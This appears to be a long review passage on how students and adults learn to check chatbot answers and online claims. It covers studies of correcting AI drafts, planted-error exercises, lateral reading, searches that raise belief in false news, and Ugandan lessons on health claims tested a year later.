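In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They showed 199 adults the chatbot's answers to six factual questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Their decisions depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the particular answer.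 People who consulted another AI tool tended to answer more accurately, but people who used ordinary web search did not.

Studies of AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it, have found a similar gap between self-ratings and test scores. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, had 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan rate their own abilities and then answer multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations. Their ratings were only weakly related to their scores. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three other comparisons, all by one research group, and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-rated and tested literacy, with a confidence interval that included zero.

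Verí describes a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, by Jin and colleagues. People's scores predicted their performance on chatbot-assisted tasks somewhat better than their ratings of their own proficiency did.

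## Courses in which students criticise and correct AI answers

Students in the French workshop spent only part of their time finding fault with a chatbot's answers. In some other courses, the main exercise is to find what is wrong with an AI-written text and correct it with evidence. Few studies of these courses have a comparison group, and even fewer count the errors that students can catch afterwards.

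### Four rounds of correcting AI drafts

Fan and Chang (2026) did both in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*. Their six-week experiment began with 744 third-year e-commerce students at a university in central China, and 639 finished.

In the first week, the students wrote a short research note without AI, which showed how well they could already write. They also learned to judge reports with a marking guide. A computer then randomly assigned each student to one of four ways of working. Over the next four weeks, each student produced four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words, which counted towards the course mark.

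Students who corrected AI drafts started each round with a complete report from Qwen 3.0, a Chinese language model. They had to evaluate it against the marking guide and submit their evaluation before they could rewrite the report and hand it in. A second group wrote their own drafts and revised them using the AI's feedback. A third group wrote their own drafts, let the AI revise them, and accepted or rejected each change, giving a reason. The rest worked without AI.

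In the sixth week, nobody could use AI. Each student received the same AI-generated report of about 1,200 words, in which Fan and Chang had planted 12 errors. Four were citation errors, in which the source either didn't exist or had reached a different conclusion from the one in the report. Four were logical fallacies, such as mistaking an effect for a cause. In the other four, the evidence did not support the conclusion, for example because the sample was too small. Students had to mark each problem and explain it, and a mark counted only if the explanation identified the planted error.

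Students who had corrected AI drafts caught 61% of the errors, compared with 53% for those who had worked with AI feedback and 51% for each of the other two groups. Correcting drafts helped students catch about 7.3 errors, up from 6.1 for those who worked without AI, with a confidence interval for the gain of roughly 0.7 to 1.8 errors. Fan and Chang adjusted the comparison for correct passages that students marked as wrong, so the gain doesn't just come from marking more passages.

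The same students scored 16.0 out of 24 on reports they wrote without AI, compared with 14.6 for students who had never used it. Students who judged the AI's edits improved their writing just as much but got no better at catching errors. Fan and Chang suggest this was because the AI had already chosen which passages to change, so students never had to search for faults. But these students also read less AI-written text, which could explain the result too.

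None of the students had lessons on how language models go wrong, so the gain came from practice. In Estonia, students read about ChatGPT's mistakes without practising, and their judgement did not improve. However, the Chinese test closely resembled the coursework and came straight after it. Nobody knows whether the students would still catch more errors a few months later, or whether they would catch more in other material, such as a chatbot's medical advice.

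### Students who handed the checking back

Students could ask the model for help while they evaluated a draft, and the platform recorded their prompts. On average, 28% of these prompts asked the model to evaluate the draft for them, for example by asking "what is wrong with this paragraph".

Before the course, students rated how readily they let AI make judgements for them on a five-point scale. Among those who corrected AI drafts, each extra point was associated with 1.4 fewer marks on the final report and more requests for the model's verdict. The advantage of correcting AI drafts over working without AI was not detectable among students who rated themselves above 3.45, about a third of the sample. These students may still have benefited a little, but those who most needed the practice seem to have gained the least.

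Fan and Chang recommend making students record their own judgement before they can consult the model. Students' satisfaction was unrelated to the number of errors they caught (correlation of 0.015), so teachers could not have found the problem by asking them how the work had gone.

### FOURCHAT and smaller courses

Students in the Spanish course FOURCHAT also looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, but the researchers measured only the habits students reported afterwards. In *FOURCHAT*, Bravo-Duarte, Villajos and Soriano (2026) evaluated the course with 150 university students of psychology, labour relations and tourism. A lottery assigned whole classes to the course (111 students) or to a control group (39).

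The course took five hours, spread over three months in late 2023. Students attended a class on ChatGPT's uses, risks and typical mistakes, followed by a talk from an AI expert. They then asked ChatGPT for scientific references on a topic from their own subject and checked whether they existed. Finally, they picked a topic and searched ChatGPT's answer for errors and biases. The control group only had to look for academic information on a topic of interest.

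The researchers asked students how often they checked information from ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rose from 3.01 to 3.16 among students who took the course and fell from 3.36 to 3.02 in the control group. The control group's decline accounts for more than two-thirds of the difference between these changes. Bravo-Duarte and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires put control students off using ChatGPT, which would have left them less to check. Trust in ChatGPT fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

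Even the effect on reported checking is doubtful. It is significant only in a one-sided test, since a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.095. The published statistics imply about 350 completed questionnaires, but 150 students answering twice would give only 300. Each student's two answers also appear to have been analysed as if they came from different people. The control students were on average two years older than the others, so the lottery did not produce similar groups.

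The control students also had much less teaching. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found similar mismatches in *Color Me Confounded*, their review of classroom comparisons between ChatGPT and other teaching. The groups often differed in teaching methods or in other ways besides the use of ChatGPT.

Cong-Lem, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Critical thinking in the age of generative AI*, report far larger gains from a 90-minute workshop for learners of English in Vietnam. They compared 38 students who attended with 34 who did not, but formed the groups by enrolment and availability instead of at random. In the United States, Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms*, gave some data science students a short video lesson before a homework assignment on AI answers. Their comparison included only ten students.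 The video group did significantly better, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out students who had never handed in the homework.

Other courses come closer to having students fully refute an AI text, but each measured progress in a single group, with no comparison group. Archila, Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking critically about scientific information generated by ChatGPT*, had 55 science students in Colombia write critiques of ChatGPT's scientific texts in Spanish and English. The students learned to argue more soundly and make better corrections. Practice at writing arguments in two languages might have had the same effect without ChatGPT.

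Hosseini built an American database course around faulty AI output (*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, 2026). In one exercise, students had to work out why an AI-generated diagram broke the rules that keep linked records consistent. The 13 students learned a lot about databases, but they answered the same seven questions before and after the course, and any good database course should produce a gain, so the result doesn't show that studying AI mistakes helped.

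### Attitudes, coursework and caught errors

These studies measure success in very different ways. A student may say that chatbots need checking, or write a thoughtful critique of a text they know is faulty, and still miss a false claim in an answer that looks sound. *Prompting as a Critical Literacy Practice in Higher Education* (Samioti, 2026) describes a Greek course in which students used ChatGPT to examine misleading texts, including a hoax article about a chocolate diet. In their written reflections, the students were cautious about ChatGPT's reliability, but the reflections don't show how many of its mistakes they caught.

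OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Bocconi University in Italy randomly assigned over 1,000 students to get access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The researchers judged the quality and originality of the students' work, which doesn't show whether the students could spot a wrong answer.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
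|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Chang | 639 students, individually randomised | Planted errors caught | 61%, against 51% without AI |
| Bravo-Duarte and colleagues | 150 students, classes drawn by lottery | Students' reports of their own checking | Up 0.15 points, against down 0.34 |
| Cong-Lem and colleagues | 72 students, not randomised | Critical-thinking scores | Gains of 0.94 to 1.23 standard deviations |
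| Lamberti and colleagues | 10 students, not randomised | Homework marks | p = 0.03, not significant without missing homework |
| Archila and colleagues | One group of 55 | Quality of written critiques | Improved |
| Hosseini | One group of 13 | Database knowledge | From 4.25 to 6.83 out of 7 |
| Samioti | One group of 46 | Reflections and questionnaires | Cautious attitudes |

Only the Chinese experiment shows that correcting AI texts helps students catch more errors. The large gains in Vietnam may be real, but it is impossible to tell from them how many wrong answers students would notice.

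### "Verification drift" in a law course

Students who know that language models make things up may still submit work containing the models' mistakes. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, encouraged students to use AI for a report on self-driving vehicles. They practised writing prompts and verifying AI output, and received feedback. *Borderline disaster* (2025), the resulting paper, reports that a notable portion of the students still included fabricated or inaccurate AI content in their assignments.

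Completely invented sources were rare. More often, a real source did not support the claim. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, Alimardani describes a student who wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars in urban areas. The prediction in the source applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student correctly reported how much material a fleet of driverless trucks had moved, but added a year that was not in the source.

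Alimardani offers one possible explanation, "verification drift", in which students start out cautious but gradually come to feel that checking is unnecessary as they read one polished passage after another. His evidence is the finished assignments of 28 of the 72 students, with their notes on how they had used AI. These show mistakes that remained, but not whether students checked less as they worked. Students might also have checked too little from the start, run out of time, or looked at the source and missed the discrepancy. The study had no untrained group, so it also cannot show whether the training reduced mistakes.

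The last explanation is worth taking seriously because Alimardani himself at first overlooked several of the mistakes, and found them only after spending several hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source. To test for drift, researchers could record which claims students look up and place equally difficult errors at the beginning and end of a long task.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' comments, also suggests that subtle errors are harder to catch. Students mostly described invented citations and false facts, probably because these are easy to check, and seemed to miss subtler mistakes in unfamiliar subjects. Arguing with the chatbot didn't reliably help, as some students found that it repeated the mistake, or apologised and agreed with them without fixing it. Students in a refutation exercise therefore need evidence other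 than a change in the chatbot's answer.

### Hidden errors in children's chatbots

Planting errors saves teachers the hours that Alimardani spent searching for mistakes. The teacher knows where the errors are and can tell students afterwards which ones they missed. The exercise also remains possible as models make fewer mistakes of their own. Researchers test professional reviewers in a similar way. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of planted errors.

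In the workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots. They described each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and chose how confident it should sound. A separate AI model graded these descriptions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the platform rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent and in character. The false replies stopped once the description was good enough. The children could not switch this feature off, and the platform did not show them that it was happening.

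Exercises with hidden errors are closer to everyday use than a worksheet headed "find the mistakes", because learners have to decide for themselves when to be suspicious. However, these workshops also included lessons on spotting false replies. Afterwards, the older students said they were more aware that chatbots make things up. The surveys did not measure how many false replies they had noticed, the youngest 76 children weren't surveyed, and there was no control group.

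The design might also lead children to conclude that a chatbot with clear instructions tells the truth, since better descriptions made the errors disappear. Clear instructions often help, as in the French workshop, but a well-instructed chatbot can still get a fact wrong. Frequent planted errors might also make children underestimate how reliable chatbots are and reject good answers. A child who discovers that a school's software gave false replies on purpose may trust the school less.

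The surveys didn't measure these drawbacks, and a simple question about trust might not reveal them. For example, some middle-school students built chatbots designed to give wrong answers, and one student still called such a chatbot "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do.

Children might also remember the falsehood and forget the correction, or never notice that anything was wrong. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, medical students said they might have absorbed incorrect information if their teachers hadn't corrected the AI-generated cases. The teachers pointed out each error and explained the reasoning behind the correction. But these are only the students' impressions, and to measure the danger, researchers would have to ask learners about the false claims weeks later.

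Teachers don't have to plant errors in secret. In *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Ramanan and colleagues, 2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 looked for mistakes in an AI's solutions to visual puzzles. Children can see for themselves that a pattern is wrong, and the mistakes don't leave them with false facts they might later repeat. But such practice may not prepare them for a wrong claim about history or health. For factual subjects, a teacher could announce that some answers will be false without saying which, then go through all of them before the lesson ends. Learners would still have to choose what to check, and the review would correct any planted errors they had believed.

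### A diagnosis exercise with 185 medical students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical course in which 185 second-year students could see how AI advice changed their own answers. The students first attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then worked through a patient case, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

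The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Weaker students gained the most. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which would fit automation bias.

The ratings are weak evidence that students could tell good changes from bad ones. A student who changes a ranking after reading the chatbot's advice can accurately report that the advice influenced them, whether the change was good or bad. The researchers would have to ask students which changes they believed were improvements.

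Everyone attended the lecture, so we can't tell from the exercise whether the lecture made students more careful. Without it, more than 26 students might have got worse, or fewer might have improved because they were more suspicious of good advice. A second attempt without AI might also have improved some rankings, because students had more time to think. Students who do unusually badly on a first attempt tend to do better on the next, which could account for part of the weaker students' gain.

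Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, measured judgement more directly by asking final-year medical students to assess GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios, five of which it had got wrong. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, a later study that cites the result, reports that the students identified errors with 56% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The students named earlier parts of their medical training that they said had helped them judge the answers, but the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether any of those parts improved their judgement.

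## Teaching students to check claims against outside sources

Someone who can't judge a chatbot's answer from their own knowledge can still look it up. Schools taught students to check claims on websites this way before ChatGPT existed, and most of the evidence comes from those lessons. The best-known method is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it.

### How fact-checkers judge a website

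Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described the method in *Lateral Reading* after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites. Participants thought aloud and could search the web freely.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two articles on bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians couldn't decide, and 60% of the students preferred the College. The College's article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, which seven of the historians remarked on.

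One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. In less than two minutes, the fact-checker had returned to the article and understood why it advised schools not to single out any group for protection from bullying.

In another task, participants had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site named a research institute as its owner, but a public relations firm working for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

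| | 10 fact-checkers | 10 historians | 25 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score for judging minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| People who found the public relations firm | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Average time they took to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Readers who left the page also had to search well. One historian searched only for "minimum wage.com" and got a page of results from the organisation being investigated. Adding "conservative?" didn't help, and the historian went back to reading the site. The fact-checker who handled the task best skipped the first four search results and chose one from a website that tracks lobbying groups.

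### A chatbot's account of a battle

In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) describe a chatbot's answer about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. According to the chatbot, an unknown British soldier started the fighting, and two or three British soldiers died. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died there. Teachers sometimes advise students to question anything that "sounds fishy", but nothing in this answer would sound fishy to a student who is still learning the history.

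The student has to check the individual claims in the chatbot's answer, starting with who fired first and how many British soldiers died. Fact-checkers normally begin by asking who is behind a page, but that is of little use here because the answer has no author. Looking up the chatbot would only tell the student that it sometimes makes mistakes, not whether this answer is right.

The student should then search in neutral words, such as "Battle of Lexington casualties", instead of pasting in the chatbot's sentence. Wineburg and Ziv recommend comparing the answer with Wikipedia, where the student can follow a claim to its source. The student must also check that a figure refers to the right event, since British soldiers died later that day at Concord and on the march back to Boston. The claim about the first shot also needs careful reading, because a student who skims a page and sees that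 the first shooter is "unknown" will miss that the chatbot blamed the British.

This takes patience but very little knowledge of the battle. In the Estonian trial, by contrast, students could check ChatGPT's answers only by solving the puzzles themselves.

### Lessons in Nebraska and Canada

Fact-checkers check claims against outside sources every day, so their success doesn't show that a few lessons can teach students to do it. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested such lessons in high schools in Lincoln, Nebraska, in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. They trained teachers, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. The comparison classes had their regular lessons.

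The researchers had first tried the lessons on 441 students elsewhere. Scores rose, but the students' answers suggested that the lessons covered too many strategies, so the researchers rewrote them to spend more time on lateral reading.

In one lesson, the teacher judges a charity's website by its appearance, noting that the address ends in ".com", the design is plain and arrows point to the donation button. Students then look outside the site and find that the charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, is highly regarded. The next example is a post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with 280,000 followers. A search shows that American regulators had repeatedly warned him about illegal claims for his products. The lesson gives students reasons to trust one source and distrust another, which a general warning about AI mistakes does not.

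Wineburg and colleagues gave students similar tasks before and after the lessons, with different material each time. Some tasks used only an unreliable source, such as an anonymous photo or a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies, so a student who had simply become more suspicious could do better on them. Suspicion alone would help less on tasks where students had to choose between two sources, such as a well-referenced Wikipedia article on gun control and a page at a Duke University web address that carried material from the gun lobby.

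Students in the taught classes improved significantly. Wineburg (2023) writes in *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better* that they "nearly doubled" their ability to make wise choices, compared with students in regular classes. Even a doubled score can be low, because students often start with low scores. In an earlier test of 3,446 American high school students with internet access, only three traced a video of supposed American election fraud to its origin in Russia.

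It is unclear how the Lincoln classes were chosen. The abstract of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a matched control group, which usually means that comparison classes were picked to resemble the taught ones. In their web summary, the researchers call the analysis "cluster-randomized", which would mean that whole classes or schools were assigned at random. If the classes were only matched, differences between their teachers could explain part of the gain.

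A larger Canadian study examined CTRL-F, a programme of about seven hours from the civic education charity CIVIX that teaches students to investigate sources, check claims and trace information back to its original context. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports on 2,278 middle and high school students who took the programme. According to CIVIX's *The Evidence*, students read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% a week after it, and the share of answers that mentioned relevant context rose from 9% to 50%.

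Most of these students had no comparison group, but 316 of them were in classes matched with control classes, which had 287 students. In this comparison too, the taught students read laterally more often. Before the lessons, students had said they preferred some lateral reading strategies, but they rarely used them. The programme narrowed this gap between what students said and did, and the studies of chatbot users found the same kind of gap.

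The Canadian figures mainly describe how students checked and explained their answers. They don't show how often students reached the right verdict or wrongly rejected a sound source. Even on a test of their ability to check, students stayed on the page about two-fifths of the time instead of looking at outside sources, and they may check less when nobody asks them to.

About six weeks after the programme, 994 of the students took another test, and their use of lateral reading had not declined. This is encouraging, though six weeks is much shorter than the year-long wait in the Ugandan trial. The 994 were fewer than half of the taught students, and no control group took the test.

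### German adults tested again after two weeks

A German trial shows why a delayed test needs a control group. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. Some participants learned to decide whether to trust a news outlet by looking it up. Others learned to search for evidence about a specific claim, which is closer to what a chatbot user has to do.

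Both groups became slightly better at telling credible information from false, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all groups, including the control group, had improved, and the differences between them were no longer detectable. Without the control group, the researchers might have concluded that the effects of the teaching had lasted.

Both trained groups searched more. Learning to investigate outlets mainly reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while learning to search for claims mainly increased trust in trustworthy ones. The second effect matters for chatbots because a good check should confirm correct answers as well as catch wrong ones.

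The German adults may have gained less than the school students because they had less practice, or because the studies measured different outcomes. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. Lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who had been taught would outscore a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 65% of the time. The three other approaches averaged between 0.35 and 0.42, but the margins of error overlap, so lateral reading may not be the best of the four.

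Across all four approaches, the teaching improved how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29), so an evaluation that only counts searches will tend to overstate how useful the lessons are. Results varied so much that Fendt and colleagues would expect a new study of lateral reading to find anything from a modest negative effect to a very large positive one.

### When searching increases belief in false claims

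More searching can make judgements worse. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans between 2019 and 2021. Professional fact-checkers rated popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and participants judged whether each article was true. Two experiments compared people who were encouraged to search online with people who were not, while the other three compared the same people's judgements before and after searching.

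| Experiment | Change in false articles rated true, in percentage points | Change in true articles rated true, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, different people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| New articles, same people | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Same articles months later, same people | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| COVID-19 articles, same people | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| New articles, different people, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

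Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the two experiments that compared people who searched with people who didn't, belief in true articles rose at least as much, so searching seems to have made people more willing to believe articles in general. In the three experiments where the same people judged articles before and after searching, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so people probably got worse at telling them apart. But those three experiments had no group that judged twice without searching, and some people might have changed their minds anyway.

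Whether searching does more harm than good depends on how many claims are false. If failing to believe a true article is as bad as believing a false one, searching reduced mistakes in the first experiment as long as fewer than 56% of the articles were false. In the second, the threshold was about 23%. If one claim in ten were false, searching would prevent more mistakes than it caused in all five experiments, by roughly 1 to 12 per 100 claims. However, people tend to look up claims they already doubt, which are more likely to be false.

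Aslett and colleagues suspect that people ran into "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little reliable information. In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what people found. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included a fair share of unreliable news sites. Among those who saw only very reliable sites, it neither increased nor reduced that belief. Because people chose their own search terms, the comparison can't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs.

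One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while no searches with "famine" alone did. Reliable publications had no reason to use the odd phrase, so searching for it led people to sites repeating the story.

Pasting in the headline or web address carried a similar risk, since 77% of such searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of others. But students pasted in only about 9% of searches, which made up roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site, so teaching students not to paste would leave most of the unreliable results.

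*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalyses the same data and concludes that how people search affects their trust in a false article more than whether they search at all. It also tried to teach better search strategies through the design of the search page, with limited success. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already sceptical, and information about the pandemic may have been easier to find than information about an obscure news story. However, *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a related set of experiments, also found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news.

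The evidence for backfiring is also weaker for clear-cut falsehoods. The fact-checkers often disagreed, so Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their vote. The effect was in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments.

Participants in the American experiments received little guidance on how to search. Aslett and colleagues note that school programmes such as the one in Lincoln teach much more than "look it up". The German trial did teach people how to search for claims and found no sign that this backfired. A teacher who only tells students to look up a chatbot's claims is doing something closer to the American experiments.

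### Checking a chatbot's citations

None of these experiments tested chatbot answers, and the risk may be different with them. If a chatbot invents a death toll for Lexington, other websites probably don't repeat it, so a search is unlikely to confirm it. But a chatbot can also repeat a popular myth, or a story its own search found in a data void, and a student's search could then appear to confirm it.

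Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, so students can start by checking those pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) finds that models often answer from the short extracts in search results without opening any page. Given identical search results, models did this in 2.6% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. They still answered most open questions correctly, but answers based only on extracts were more often out of date.

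When an answer was out of date, 27 of the 33 citations attached to the claim in question failed to support it, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. Someone who accepted an answer only if its citation supported it would therefore have accepted about 99% of the current answers and 18% of the outdated ones. That gives a d' of about 3.3, compared with 0.6 in Shaw and Nave's laboratory.

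This calculation assumes that the reader opens every citation and never misreads one. It also covers only outdated answers, and a page that supports a claim can itself be wrong. Still, opening the cited page looks like one of the most useful habits a lesson could teach. Few people do it, judging by how rarely users clicked on ChatGPT's references. Students also need to compare the page with the exact claim, because a real source may not support it, as in the Australian law reports.

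Finding an independent source is harder. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports that most of the Microsoft Copilot users it studied thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. Many checked its answers with the same search engine they believed it had used. If the chatbot's answer and the student's check both rely on the same unreliable page, their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct. A second search can still help if the student opens the full pages when the chatbot used only extracts.

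The search page may also begin with another AI-written summary. A student who stops there has only compared two AI answers, possibly based on the same pages. To read laterally, the student has to open a page with an identifiable author or publisher. This may not work better in practice, since Yazan and colleagues linked more accurate answers to consulting another AI tool but not to ordinary web search. But their participants chose their own methods, so the difference may come from the people or the questions they looked up.

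Some organisations have already adapted their lessons to cover AI. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, from the team behind the Lincoln study, teaches students how chatbots produce information and has them investigate a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. Stanford's CRAFT project, which publishes classroom materials about AI, offers a 60-minute lesson by Mah, *How do I fact-check AI search results?* Students practise lateral reading on AI answers and learn to ask for better ones.

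Neither organisation reports testing its lesson. The results from Lincoln and Canada can't substitute for a test, because much of what those students learned was how to find out who runs a website. A trial of the new lessons would need to give students both right and wrong chatbot answers, including some with citations that don't support them, and let the students search the web as they would at home.

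## School lessons on health claims in Uganda, tested a year later

Studies of lessons in checking AI answers rarely test learners more than a few days after the teaching ends. The French pupils, for example, took their test after two days. Evidence on whether such skills can last therefore has to come from other kinds of teaching. In Uganda, primary school children learned to judge claims about medical treatments, a closely related skill, and took a test a year later. The lessons took place in 2016 and involved no AI output.

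### Nine lessons on treatments

The lessons came from a project called Informed Health Choices. For *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention on the ability* (2020), Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues invited a random sample of schools in central Uganda to take part. They then assigned 60 schools to the lessons and 60 to a control group by lottery. Together, the schools had more than 12,000 children in the fifth year of primary school, most aged 10 to 12.

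Teachers in the first group attended a two-day workshop and then taught one 80-minute lesson a week for nine weeks. The children read a comic-book story about John and Julie, who learn how to think about treatments. They discussed more examples in class and did written exercises. The lessons covered 12 concepts. Some were about poor reasons for believing a claim, such as an expert's recommendation or a treatment's long history of use. Others were about what a fair test of a treatment looks like.

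An invented example illustrates two of the concepts. A girl has a cough. Her neighbour once drank ginger tea for a cough and was well within a week, so the neighbour tells her that ginger tea cures coughs. One concept is that personal experience is usually an unreliable guide to what a treatment does. Many coughs clear up on their own, so the neighbour might have recovered just as quickly without the tea.

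The other concept is that you need a comparison to know what a treatment does. Suppose 80 out of 100 children with coughs recover within a week of drinking the tea. If 80 out of 100 similar children recover without it, the tea made no difference. If only 50 do, the comparison gives the girl a good reason to believe the neighbour.

### What the children still knew after a year

The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each concept. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 9 right on average (39%), and the pass mark was 13. The children took the test at the end of term and again a year later.

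| | Lessons, end of term | No lessons, end of term | Lessons, a year later | No lessons, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 62.4% | 43.1% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Passed | 69.0% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| At least 20 answers right | 18.6% | 0.9% | 28.9% | 4.9% |

After adjusting for the schools' location and ownership, Nsangi and colleagues found that the lessons raised the average score by 20.0 percentage points at the end of term and by 16.7 points a year later (95% confidence interval 13.9 to 19.5).

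The taught children did better on the second test than on the first, but the lessons may not be the reason, since the untaught children improved even more. Nsangi and colleagues considered chance, better reading and practice from the first test, among other explanations, and found none convincing. In later trials, control groups of Ugandan parents and of Kenyan and Rwandan teenagers also took the same test twice, and their results hardly changed, which is another reason to doubt that practice explains the improvement. But younger children may learn more from repeating a test, or may have benefited from another year at school.

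Only 62% of enrolled children in the schools with lessons took the second test, and only 45% in the control schools. In a worst-case calculation, the researchers left out the highest-scoring taught children until both groups had the same share of pupils missing. This reduced the taught children's advantage to 6.4 points. That scenario is unlikely because it assumes that the missing control children would have scored very high, but it shows that absence alone could not have produced the whole effect.

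The test also included two questions on a concept the lessons had left out, that a person may get better after a treatment without the treatment being the cause. A year later, 36% of the taught children answered both correctly, compared with 27% of the others. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, about half the average difference for the concepts in the lessons. This may be a modest case of transfer, although the new concept is closely related to the taught ones. The schools with lessons also had more good readers, who may have found any question easier.

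The lessons had less effect on what children said they did or would do. After a year, 66% of taught children said they would be likely to find out the basis for a treatment claim, compared with 58% of the control group. When asked about the last such claim they had heard, 54% of the taught group and 49% of the control group said they had thought about its basis, a difference that could be due to chance. Like the adults who said they verified chatbot answers, the children may have overstated how much they question claims.

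### Parents who listened to a podcast

The project also made a podcast for parents. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents*, Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 675 parents of children at the trial schools to hear either the podcast or ordinary public announcements about health. A research assistant visited each parent once a week and played two episodes. The podcast lasted about an hour and a half in total, over seven to ten weeks, and parents could replay it on a portable player.

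The podcast covered nine concepts, eight of which were also in the school lessons. Each main episode told a story containing a treatment claim and explained how to judge it. According to *Development of mass media resources to improve the ability of parents*, the presenters stressed that the podcast explained why some claims are trustworthy and others are not, whereas other health programmes tell people what to choose. Like their children, the parents learned general rules, but without exercises or class discussion.

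Parents who had heard the podcast averaged 67.8% on a similar test soon afterwards, compared with 52.4% in the control group. A year later, the averages were 58.9% and 52.6%. The adjusted difference between the groups fell from 15.5 points to 6.7.

Semakula and colleagues report that the parents retained 71% of what they had learned. They compared the podcast group's second score with its first, after subtracting the score expected from guessing, and left out the control group. The same method gives the schoolchildren a retention rate of 127%, because it includes improvement that also occurred in schools without the lessons. The parents kept 43% of their original advantage over their control group, and the children kept 84% of theirs.

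Semakula and colleagues also found two unwanted results after a year. Parents in the podcast group were 8 percentage points less likely than the others to say they had thought about the basis of the last treatment claim they heard, though this difference was only borderline significant. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to say they would take part in research comparing treatments. The first result could mean that the podcast made parents less careful, or that it gave them a stricter idea of what counts as thinking about a claim's basis.

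Some knowledge may have passed from children to parents. After a year, parents of children at schools that taught the lessons scored about 4 points higher than parents of children at other schools, whichever recordings the parents had heard. The researchers found no such difference in the first test, so the children may have talked about the lessons at home during the year. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the parents volunteered at school meetings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

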